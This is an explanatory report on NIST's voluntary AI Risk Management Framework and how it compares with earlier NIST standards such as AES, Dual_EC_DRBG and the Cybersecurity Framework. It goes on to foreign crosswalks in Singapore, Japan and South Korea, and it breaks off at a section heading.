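# US voluntary technical standards as de facto international AI governance

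## NIST and its AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide of about forty pages for organisations that want to find, measure and reduce the harm their AI systems might cause. NIST cannot require anyone to follow it, but companies, insurers, auditors, universities and foreign governments refer to it, which raises the question of how far one country's voluntary guidance can substitute for international rules on AI.

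### A measurement agency and its mandate

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to improve what NIST (2009) calls the "second-rate measurement infrastructure" of American industry, which lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. According to IEEE's *NIST*, the agency took its present name in 1988, when its job widened from calibration and reference materials to helping new technology reach industry. It did not become a regulator. NIST can publish a method for testing a medical device, but manufacturers don't have to use it, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe device off the market.

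NIST's standing in AI rests on its long experience with testing. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi's testimony to Congress on the agency's behalf, traces that experience to the 1960s, when NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint systems. Tabassi argued that NIST gains influence without legal power because it drafts its guidelines in the open and takes comments from industry, universities and civil society, so people trust the guidelines and use them. Foreign experts also take part, which Tabassi said makes other countries more likely to take a similar approach. Tabassi was speaking to legislators who oversee the agency, so this is a theory that still needs evidence.

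NIST's guidance for the most advanced AI systems is also voluntary. The government's AI testing centre, which is part of NIST, has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. With two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during training and evaluation. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that such titles use "super intelligence" because a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

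Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The provision, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to work with other public and private bodies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". NIST therefore could not have made the framework mandatory. Congress also told NIST to include methods for developing and assessing trustworthy systems, common definitions of terms such as transparency, safety and fairness, and case studies. The framework had to align with international standards "as appropriate" and could not prescribe particular technology products. Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work under the same section in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025. These amounts were ceilings, and the funding itself required a separate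 vote.

NIST then asked for public comments, held three workshops, and released a concept paper and two drafts. It published version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the statutory deadline.

### Guidance, standard, regulation and treaty

Documents that describe good conduct with AI differ in who agrees on the text and who has to obey it, though people often call any of them a "standard" or a "rule."

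The AI RMF is guidance, which is advice that one body issues on its own authority. A consensus standard comes from a recognised standards organisation, whose members agree on the text under open rules. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify a company against it. A regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can punish those who break it. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, creates obligations between states, and it generally reaches a company only after a state has written those obligations into its own law.

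NIST blurs the line between guidance and consensus standard by calling its *AI Risk Management Framework* a "consensus resource" on its website, built over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. Those organisations contributed and commented, but NIST issued the text. The US government can therefore tell NIST to change it, as the White House did in July 2025, whereas a committee of many members has to agree before a consensus standard changes. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) confirms that a revision is in progress.

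A de facto standard is a document that people widely follow although no law or treaty requires it. Evidence that the AI RMF is a de facto standard must therefore come from how people use it, not from its wording.

Legal pressure can produce such behaviour without a direct command. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, points to a Texas law that gives a company a defence if it complies with the AI RMF or a comparable framework, and to American courts that accept advisory guidelines as evidence of reasonable care. Fryc concludes that such frameworks are on their way to becoming "de facto legal requirements". Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF, which suggests that they are not yet under a general duty to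 do so.

### What the framework contains

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The document opens with the difficulties of managing such risk in AI, and then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable, meaning that it does the job it is for and keeps doing it under the expected conditions
- safe, meaning that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
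- secure and resilient against attack and unexpected events
- accountable and transparent, so that people can learn what the system did and who made the decisions about it
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, when data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate, and less accurate for some groups than for others. NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify their choices. It leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgement.

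The second half of the document contains the Core, a catalogue of outcomes grouped under four functions. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility for all its AI systems | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes one system, its setting and the people it could harm | 5 | 18 |
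| Measure | Tests the system and monitors it in use | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

A subcategory is usually a sentence or two describing a finished state. One reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." By a simple count, 37 of the 72 subcategories call for some kind of documentation, including 15 of the 18 in Map. NIST says that the list is not a checklist and that the order is flexible, although most users would start with Govern and go on to Map. An organisation may work through all 72 subcategories or select the ones that suit its resources.

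Two kinds of companion material make the framework more concrete. The Playbook is an online collection of suggested actions for achieving the framework's outcomes and, like the framework, is voluntary. A profile is a version of the framework for a particular technology, sector or use, such as hiring. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its goals, then use the gap between them as a work plan. NIST prescribes no template, and others can write profiles too. NIST (2025) refers readers to a State Department profile on AI and human rights.

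NIST's best-known profile is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas in it and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied to one of the framework's four functions. An unsigned web summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the twelve areas: information that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; confabulation (the confident statement of falsehoods); harmful bias; data privacy; information security; information integrity; intellectual property; environmental impacts; the way people and AI systems work together; and problems that come in through suppliers' components. Each organisation decides which of these matter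 to it.

### A hospital buys a triage chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot for its website. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to call an ambulance, come in today, book an appointment or stay at home. A small vendor sells the chatbot, which it built on a large language model rented from a bigger company. The steps in this hypothetical case follow NIST's subcategories.

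Under Govern, the hospital begins work before anyone talks to the vendor. It inventories its AI systems, works out which laws apply (probably including those on health privacy and medical devices) and trains the staff involved. Senior management takes responsibility for the decision to deploy. Because the product comes from outside, the hospital also writes a supplier policy and a fall-back plan in case the chatbot fails, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. The documents at this stage are an AI policy, an inventory entry, a chart of responsibilities and the fall-back plan. The hospital decides whether the responsible manager should be a doctor and whether a safety committee can veto the purchase.

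Map covers the hospital's use of this particular chatbot. Staff write down what it is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge and how a person will oversee it. They consider foreseeable users, such as a man who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, a parent writing about a baby, or a patient who struggles with English, and estimate how likely and how serious each possible harm is. They also assess components from outside suppliers, which can be difficult because, as NIST warns, a developer may not be open about how it measured risk. Finally, the hospital records how much risk it is willing to bear. It uses the statement of intended use, the impact assessment and the written risk tolerance to make a first decision to go ahead or stop. It might exclude children, or have a nurse read every answer that tells a patient to stay at home, but NIST does not recommend for or against either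 choice.

Under Measure, the hospital tests the chatbot. It picks metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and records which risks it cannot measure. If it replays 1,000 old patient messages, 100 of them emergencies, and the chatbot fails to recognise 4 of the emergencies, the miss rate is 4 per cent. NIST wants measures of uncertainty reported alongside results, and with only 100 emergencies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 per cent. NIST also recommends comparing systems with a human baseline, here the hospital's own triage nurses, but concedes that such comparisons are hard to make systematically because machines and people perform tasks differently. People who did not build the chatbot help assess it. The hospital also checks security, privacy and bias, gives patients a way to report problems, and keeps monitoring the chatbot after launch. This work produces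 a test report, a list of unmeasured risks and a monitoring record.

NIST's framework leaves the hospital to decide whether a miss rate of 4 per cent is good enough. The closest NIST comes to a pass mark is a subcategory on safety, under which the remaining risk should not exceed the organisation's own risk tolerance. If the hospital set its tolerance at 5 per cent, the test result is within its limit. A neighbouring hospital with a tolerance of 1 per cent would reject the same chatbot on the same result, and both would have followed the framework correctly. NIST has kept to this approach since. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes a draft method that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

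In the Manage function, the hospital acts on what it has learned. It decides whether the chatbot achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it, and compares it with solutions that don't use AI, such as more nurses on the telephone. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk. For example, it could mitigate a risk by sending every mention of chest pain straight to a nurse, or transfer one by making the vendor pay for certain losses. The hospital gives someone the authority to switch the chatbot off. It also has someone monitor the underlying language model, because its developer may update it and last month's test results may no longer hold. It documents the remaining risks to patients and informs the people affected if something goes wrong. These steps produce a deployment decision, a risk treatment plan, a statement of remaining risk and an incident log.

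NIST comes close to a prohibition at one point. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm already under way or a danger of catastrophe, NIST says the organisation should safely stop building and using it until the risks are under adequate control. However, the hospital again decides whether a risk is unacceptable. It also decides whether to show any of these documents to an outsider, unless a law or contract removes that choice.

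### Why the text spreads, and what it lacks

Several of NIST's design choices make the AI RMF easy to adopt outside the United States. It is free, whereas ISO sells its standards. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector and intended it to work under both US and foreign law. It describes outcomes rather than methods, so a bank in Brazil and a hospital in Ohio can achieve them differently. Users also set their own risk tolerance, so a foreign government can recommend the framework without adopting American views on which risks are acceptable.

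Voluntary use appeals to businesses. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued at the launch that small companies could adopt more of the framework as they grew, without fear of regulatory penalties. Dhiman uses the example of a clinical decision-support system, similar to the triage chatbot, to show that the same body of evidence can support use of the AI RMF, certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and compliance with the EU's AI Act. Dhiman also cautions that this does not make the three interchangeable, because the AI RMF is advice, ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate and the AI Act is law.

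Each of these advantages has a drawback. A framework that suits every risk tolerance cannot set a threshold, so no company can fail it. A company that has carried out five subcategories and one that has carried out all 72 can both truthfully say they use the AI RMF. NIST does not inspect companies or issue certificates that would help customers distinguish between them. At the same launch, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the framework a good start and said that guidance would have to become much more specific before people could recognise their own situation in it. Sector profiles partly address that objection, but they do not provide enforcement.

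NIST acknowledges that use of the AI RMF alone will not create the incentives that good risk management needs. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable. This second limitation is probably manageable for a triage chatbot, since hospitals have long experience of weighing missed emergencies against crowded waiting rooms. It is more serious for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, because governments and developers have not agreed on a figure for how much catastrophic risk is too much.

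In 2023 NIST had no measurements of whether the framework works and left developing them to future activities. Don Graves, then deputy secretary of commerce, named two of the open questions at the launch. One was whether organisations in the US and around the world would build the framework into their standards and practices, which can partly be measured by counting users. The other, which Graves called the key question, was whether its use would lead to more trustworthy AI. That depends on how much organisations change because of the framework, which cannot be judged from the number of users alone. The international reach of the AI RMF raises a third question, whether the spread of voluntary guidance can replace a binding agreement between states on the risks of advanced AI. To do that, the guidance would have to restrain even developers and governments that would rather ignore it.

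## How earlier NIST standards spread worldwide

NIST documents were used abroad long before the AI RMF. NIST's encryption standards protect websites, phones and bank transfers in most countries, and several foreign governments have drawn on its Cybersecurity Framework for national guidance. The encryption standards spread because two devices need the same encryption to communicate and a laboratory can test whether a product implements it correctly. The Cybersecurity Framework spread for different reasons, since organisations can follow it in part, adapt it or ignore it. NIST has also had one serious failure, a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a US intelligence agency's back door. The episode later made foreign experts wary of that agency's ciphers.

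### An open competition for encryption

By the mid-1990s, the Data Encryption Standard, a US cipher from the 1970s, was out of date because a purpose-built machine could try all of its 56-bit keys, about 72 quadrillion in total. In 1997, NIST called for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and required its design to be unclassified and publicly disclosed. Federal agencies would use the chosen design to protect sensitive information, and companies could use it too.

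In 1998, NIST accepted 15 candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked outside cryptographers to help analyse them (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999, *Status Report on the First Round*). Cryptographers then spent two rounds trying to break the candidates. The winner was Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*). A foreign government that adopted AES was therefore adopting a Belgian design that its own experts had been free to attack, so it did not have to take the design on trust. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) describes the project as a joint effort of government, industry and academics. Smid led the work at NIST, so this is the organiser's view, but the Belgian win is good evidence that outsiders had influence.

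AES spread largely because encrypted systems have to interoperate. The sender and receiver of an encrypted message need the same algorithm as well as the right key. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the ciphers it supports, and the website picks one. A phone that supported only its maker's own cipher could not connect to most websites, even if the cipher were excellent. Each new user of AES therefore makes it harder for everyone else to do without it. A country with a large enough market can still sustain its own cipher, as China has done with SM4, although companies that sell both there and elsewhere may have to support both ciphers.

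*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) estimates that AES brought the study's 169 survey respondents about $8.9 billion in benefits, against costs to NIST of $127 million, a ratio of 70 to 1 (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, 2019). NIST also announced an estimate of 1,976 to 1 for the whole economy. The smaller figure is safer to rely on, because the larger one depends on how well the respondents represent everyone else, and NIST commissioned the study.

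### Laboratory validation under FIPS 140

AES is easy to test because a given key and block of text have exactly one correct output. A laboratory can feed a product known inputs and check its outputs. NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program covers this check. A companion programme tests the hardware or software around the algorithm against FIPS 140, a federal standard on matters such as how a product stores its keys. According to NIST, accredited independent laboratories do the testing.

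US federal agencies have to use validated products when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, so manufacturers that want to sell to them pay for validation. These manufacturers have little reason to build a different version for customers abroad, so a rule that binds only US agencies can shape products sold in other countries.

Validation shows that a product implements a standard correctly, but the product can still be unsafe if the standard's algorithm is flawed.

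### The suspected back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. Computers produce them with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that expands a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. NIST published a standard with four such generators in June 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history of one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, from public documents and released emails. Dual_EC_DRBG was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was measurably biased.

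The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s*. To produce an output, it multiplies Q by *s* and releases all but 16 bits of the result's x-coordinate. Its next secret number is the x-coordinate of *s*P. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person can reconstruct *s*Q from an output by trying up to 65,536 candidates for the missing bits, which takes a computer little time. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next secret number. That person can then predict every later output, including the ones that become encryption keys. For anyone who didn't already know *d*, computing it from P and Q was infeasible.

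The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, supplied the algorithm and the points. In October 2004, John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked where one of the points, Q, came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that the NSA had blocked a way of generating Q that would have made such a private key much harder to know. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

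Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway sent NIST a paper in March 2006 on bias in the output of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, and two researchers in the Netherlands improved the attack in May. NIST published the algorithm in June without fixing the bias. In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed how a back door in it could work. NIST declined to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers needed to use the back door.

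The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) did not provide an independent check either. Its committee's 2003 draft on random-number generation did not include Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that contained the algorithm. ISO's final 2005 standard included Dual_EC_DRBG. Bernstein and colleagues are severe critics of the NSA, but the voting record supports their description of this as a "blunt takeover".

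Users had no technical reason to choose the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, because two computers can communicate while using different generators. It reached them mainly through software suppliers. NIST's validation lists showed it in dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries, including one from the security company RSA that used it by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default.

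That report came after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"* points out that an innocent explanation can almost always be made to fit, so the back door is still best described as "suspected". But the leaked memos, the blocked alternative and the reported payment all suggest that the weakness was deliberate.

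NIST advised against using the algorithm in September 2013. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance the following April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and made the removal final in 2015. Expert reviewers, who included the Belgian professor Bart Preneel, blamed thin in-house expertise and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it, and urged NIST to hire more experts and hold open competitions where appropriate.

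### Resistance to Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices with little computing power, in the summer of 2013, shortly before the Snowden reports on Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014 the United States proposed them for an ISO standard on lightweight cryptography, and NSA employees who had helped design them became editors of the project.

ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* criticises the NSA for publishing the ciphers without a security analysis or an explanation of its design choices. Experts on the ISO committee had the same complaint, and some brought up Dual_EC_DRBG. NSA staff told the committee that the agency knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher. In 2017 they released a document meant to explain the design, but it mostly cited other people's analyses. They also refused to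 tell the committee whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not published.

The ciphers needed roughly two-thirds support from ISO members to advance. The first formal ballot fell just short, with 15 in favour, 8 against and 26 abstentions. The second passed at 15 to 7, but the committee decided that serious objections remained and voted again, this time 14 to 8. In April 2018, 8 of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained. The committee had too little information to trust the ciphers, but it stressed that it was not declaring them insecure.

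The defeat was only partial. In November 2018 ISO published two other standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Still, foreign experts had stopped a US proposal by demanding reasons and voting against it when they got none, which they had failed to do with Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The faster switch to post-quantum standards

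A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that computers now use to agree on keys and sign data. To replace them, NIST again held an open competition, calling for designs in 2016 and publishing its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, came from teams with many members at European institutions.

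On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators and suppliers of US national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster, after AI found something that weakens cryptography already in use (Kelley, 2026, *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the NSA's call. US officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

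Much of the pressure to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms comes from binding rules. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Neither rule applies to Google, which has set itself a 2029 target, or to British organisations, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also told to speed up.

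Anthropic published results that same week that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said it had no practical way to break either standard but was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The NSA was therefore urging organisations to move quickly to algorithms whose security had just become slightly less certain. This uncertainty is a reason to build systems in which the algorithm is easy to replace, as the NSA also recommended. The results are also an example of open review, since NIST published the designs in full and a company outside the government could look for weaknesses and announce what it found.

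### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 and version 2.0 in 2024. Like the AI RMF, it is voluntary and lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards, grouped under functions such as Protect, Detect and Respond. NIST added a Govern function in version 2.0 partly to match the AI RMF, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework spread partly through translation. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency produced the first translation, and by 2019 NIST had also counted versions in Italian, Hebrew, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* page lists version 1.1 in 12 languages and version 2.0 in 11. For version 2.0, NIST paid a contractor to produce five translations, including the German and Thai ones. Outside groups produced the other six, among them the Japanese agency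 and a group of security professionals in Greece. For version 1.1, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Brazil-US Business Council supplied the Portuguese text, and the US embassy in Kyiv supported the Ukrainian one. So there was demand abroad, but the US government and American businesses also promoted the framework, as NIST staff did in 2024 at government talks with Japan, the Philippines and Poland.

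Some governments wrote their own versions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST counts a document as an adaptation if it draws substantially on the framework's text and adds original content. It lists four: Israel's Cyber Defense Doctrine, Italy's National Framework for Cyber Security, a Scottish action plan for the public sector, and Uruguay's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST noted that Uruguay's had reached version 4.0 and that its government was still promoting it in 2021. Because the framework is a list of outcomes, a government can change it without causing problems for anyone else. If Uruguay had instead altered the AES encryption standard, its computers could not have exchanged encrypted messages with anyone using the original.

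The framework seems to have had much less effect on foreign law. The Law Library of Congress (2023), in *New Law Library Report Examines Cybersecurity Laws of Several Countries*, searched the cybersecurity laws of Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. It found no direct reference to the framework, although all ten countries had a translation in one of their languages. It did find references in government guidance, policy papers and technical reports. The researchers looked for the framework by name, so they would have missed a law that borrowed its ideas without credit, and their sample included none of the four governments with adaptations.

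No official test shows whether an organisation follows the framework. NIST listed conformity assessment as an area for future work in a 2013 draft (Chemical Facility Security News, 2013), but it offers no certification and has no plans for a conformity assessment programme. It also lets each organisation decide how to measure whether the framework works for it. Without a test, surveys of how many organisations use the framework have to rely on what organisations say about themselves. A 2017 executive order requires US federal agencies to use the framework, and some companies require their suppliers to use it.

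### Which precedent the AI RMF resembles

| | AES and post-quantum standards | Dual_EC_DRBG | Simon and Speck | Cybersecurity Framework | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a user lose by deviating? | Yes, products may fail to connect | No, other generators work better | Only where other devices use them | Only if a customer or a rule requires it | Only if a customer or a rule requires it |
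| Can a laboratory test conformity? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who took part in drafting? | Competing teams from many countries; NIST chose | The NSA, through NIST | The NSA | NIST, with public comments | NIST, with public comments |
| Can foreigners check the result? | Yes, by attacking a public design | In part; they could not rule out a secret key | In part; the NSA withheld its reasoning | They can check the text but not its effect | They can check the text but not its effect |

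The AI RMF is closest to the Cybersecurity Framework on all four points. A hospital's triage chatbot works equally well whether its managers follow the AI RMF, another framework or none, so they don't face the kind of pressure to adopt NIST's version that led organisations to adopt AES. Legal pressure does not fully make up for this, because a company can also qualify for the Texas defence by following a comparable framework.

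A laboratory cannot test conformity with the AI RMF the way it tests conformity with AES, because the framework sets no common threshold. Adding one would make conformity easier to test but would make the framework harder to adopt abroad.

Both frameworks were drafted much more openly than Dual_EC_DRBG, whose real designers NIST did not name. But neither came from an open competition like the AES contest, which a Belgian team won. A foreign expert who comments on the AI RMF depends on NIST to act on the comment, and NIST does not always do so, as Gjøsteen found in 2006. The NSA's involvement in AI guidance may also revive old suspicions. The agency is a named co-author of the 2026 practices for incidents during AI training, which is better than a hidden role. But disclosure may not be enough to prevent suspicion, since ISO experts rejected Simon and Speck knowing that the NSA had designed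 them.

Foreign readers can check the text of the AI RMF more easily than they could check Dual_EC_DRBG, because a list of outcomes in plain English cannot conceal a secret key. But they cannot check whether following the framework makes AI systems safer, or whether a particular company follows it. Anyone with a computer can test an AES product against the published answers, but a foreign government would have to ask an American developer of frontier models whether it had followed the AI RMF.

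## Mapping the framework onto foreign and international standards

No laboratory can test conformity with the AI RMF, so a foreign government that wants to relate its AI guidance to NIST's has to compare the texts. Officials usually do this with a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one framework to items in another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* has twelve entries. NIST and INCITS, an American standards organisation, supplied three each. Three more came from organisations in Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and the rest came from Microsoft, a software trade association and a research centre at Berkeley.

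A crosswalk doesn't change either text. NIST has more influence if an international committee writes NIST's ideas into a standard. That process takes years, but the resulting standard carries more weight in trade law.

### Reading one row of the Singapore crosswalk

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its data-protection commission announced AI Verify, a voluntary framework for testing AI systems, in May 2022. It has 11 principles, such as transparency and fairness, which IMDA divides into numbered criteria and processes. Like the AI RMF, it has no pass mark. According to FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, IMDA and NIST compared the two frameworks down to individual processes and published the resulting crosswalk in October 2023.

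The table in NIST (2023) has 19 rows, one for each category of the AI RMF. This is the row for suppliers, slightly reworded:

| AI RMF | AI Verify |
|---|---|
| Manage 3: the organisation manages what outside suppliers bring, both risks and benefits | 1.1 (transparency), 3.13 (reproducibility), 8.1 to 8.3 (data governance) and 9.5 (accountability) |

Suppose a bank in Singapore scores loan applications with a model it bought from a supplier. It has completed AI Verify, and an American partner asks how it handles supplier risk under the AI RMF. The bank finds Manage 3 in the left column and reads across. The first digit of each item identifies the principle, so 8 is data governance. "8.1 to 8.3" means that every process in those sections is relevant. In other rows, a three-part number such as 9.1.1 refers to a single process. The bank looks up the listed items in AI Verify, collects the records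 it made for each, and sends them to the partner.

The row helps the bank find the right records, but those records may not be enough. NIST divides Manage 3 into two subcategories, one on third-party resources in general and one on monitoring pre-trained models. The crosswalk maps only to the category, so the bank could have complete records for every item in the row and still have no record of how it monitors the model it bought. The same data-governance sections also appear under Govern 6, Map 4 and Measure 2, so one set of records can count towards four categories.

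The crosswalk, which covers documents and procedures, also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests. IMDA provides software that runs repeatable tests of a model for qualities such as robustness, and NIST has no equivalent toolkit to match it to. FPF notes that the results can still be useful under the AI RMF, for example as the fairness metrics that NIST suggests.

In 2023 AI Verify was designed for conventional predictive models, so the first crosswalk would not have helped the hospital with its triage chatbot. IMDA supplied a second crosswalk, to the Generative AI Profile, in May 2025. The table in NIST (2025) is much more detailed, with 212 suggested actions by a simple count. Every action has at least one counterpart in AI Verify, but many share the same one. A single process, Accountability 9.10.1, appears next to 19 actions. A company that completes it can cite it as evidence for all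 19, although NIST listed them separately because they are different pieces of work.

### The Japanese and Korean crosswalks

Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST published a crosswalk of terminology on 29 April 2024 and one of concepts on 17 September. Both compare the AI RMF with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. *Crosswalk 2*, the table of concepts, is more informative than the Singapore tables because it has a column for similarities and differences. Its 39 topics come from NIST's Playbook, and Japan identified the passages of its guidelines that address each one.

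For 33 of the 39 topics, the entry is "No differences noted." The other six are:

| Topic | AI RMF | Japanese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | A risk to consider, with red teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses) as a response | A risk to consider |
| Monitoring after deployment | Regular monitoring | Regular monitoring, plus incentives to report problems |
| Retiring a system | Mechanisms and responsibilities for shutting it down safely | Informing stakeholders after the service ends |
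| Diversity | Diverse participants, with expertise from several disciplines | Diverse participants |
| Drift (performance that changes over time) | A possible risk, with regular monitoring to detect it | A possible risk |
| Pre-trained models | Monitoring for problems such as bias and loss of privacy, with documented controls | More detail on security, including attacks that poison a model |

A company could follow both the NIST and Japanese texts on all six points. The texts differ most on retiring a system, where NIST's focuses on the shutdown and Japan's on what people learn afterwards.

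The 33 matches are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. According to a footnote, "No differences noted" means only that the reviewers found no major conceptual difference. Some topics are also very broad. Under "Governance", the table compares all 19 subcategories of the Govern function with large parts of the Japanese guidelines and records no differences. Because the topics came from NIST, the table has no row for Japanese principles without an American counterpart, such as fair competition.

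South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) supplied a crosswalk, dated 23 December 2024 in NIST's list, between the AI RMF and its own Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI. TTA was willing to do the matching itself, which suggests some demand from the Korean side.

### Adoption or comparability

NIST states in a disclaimer on its list that including a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. NIST staff check that a submission represents the AI RMF accurately and isn't an advertisement. They are also supposed to accept only crosswalks to resources that are free online, but they seem to apply this rule loosely, since the list includes crosswalks to several standards that ISO sells.

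A crosswalk is poor evidence of adoption. On 26 January 2023, the day it released the AI RMF, NIST also published crosswalks to the OECD's recommendation on AI, the proposed EU AI Act and a US executive order. All three predated the framework, which nobody had yet had time to adopt. Singapore also announced AI Verify eight months before NIST finished version 1.0. An adaptation such as Uruguay's version of the Cybersecurity Framework is stronger evidence, because it had to draw on NIST's text.

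A close resemblance to the AI RMF does not prove American influence. NIST adapted the framework's definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, and took its account of social responsibility from another ISO standard. A Japanese guideline that resembles the AI RMF may therefore have drawn on the same sources.

Crosswalks show that foreign officials thought the AI RMF important enough to study closely. They also save companies money, which FPF gives as one of their purposes, because companies can reuse evidence. They could help make the AI RMF a hub. If Singapore, Japan and South Korea each publish a crosswalk to it, companies can use the framework to match one country's guidance to another's, though passages linked through two loose matches may have little in common. But a good crosswalk also gives a country less reason to adopt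 the AI RMF, because its companies can follow domestic guidance and still deal with American customers.

### From a NIST draft to an ISO standard

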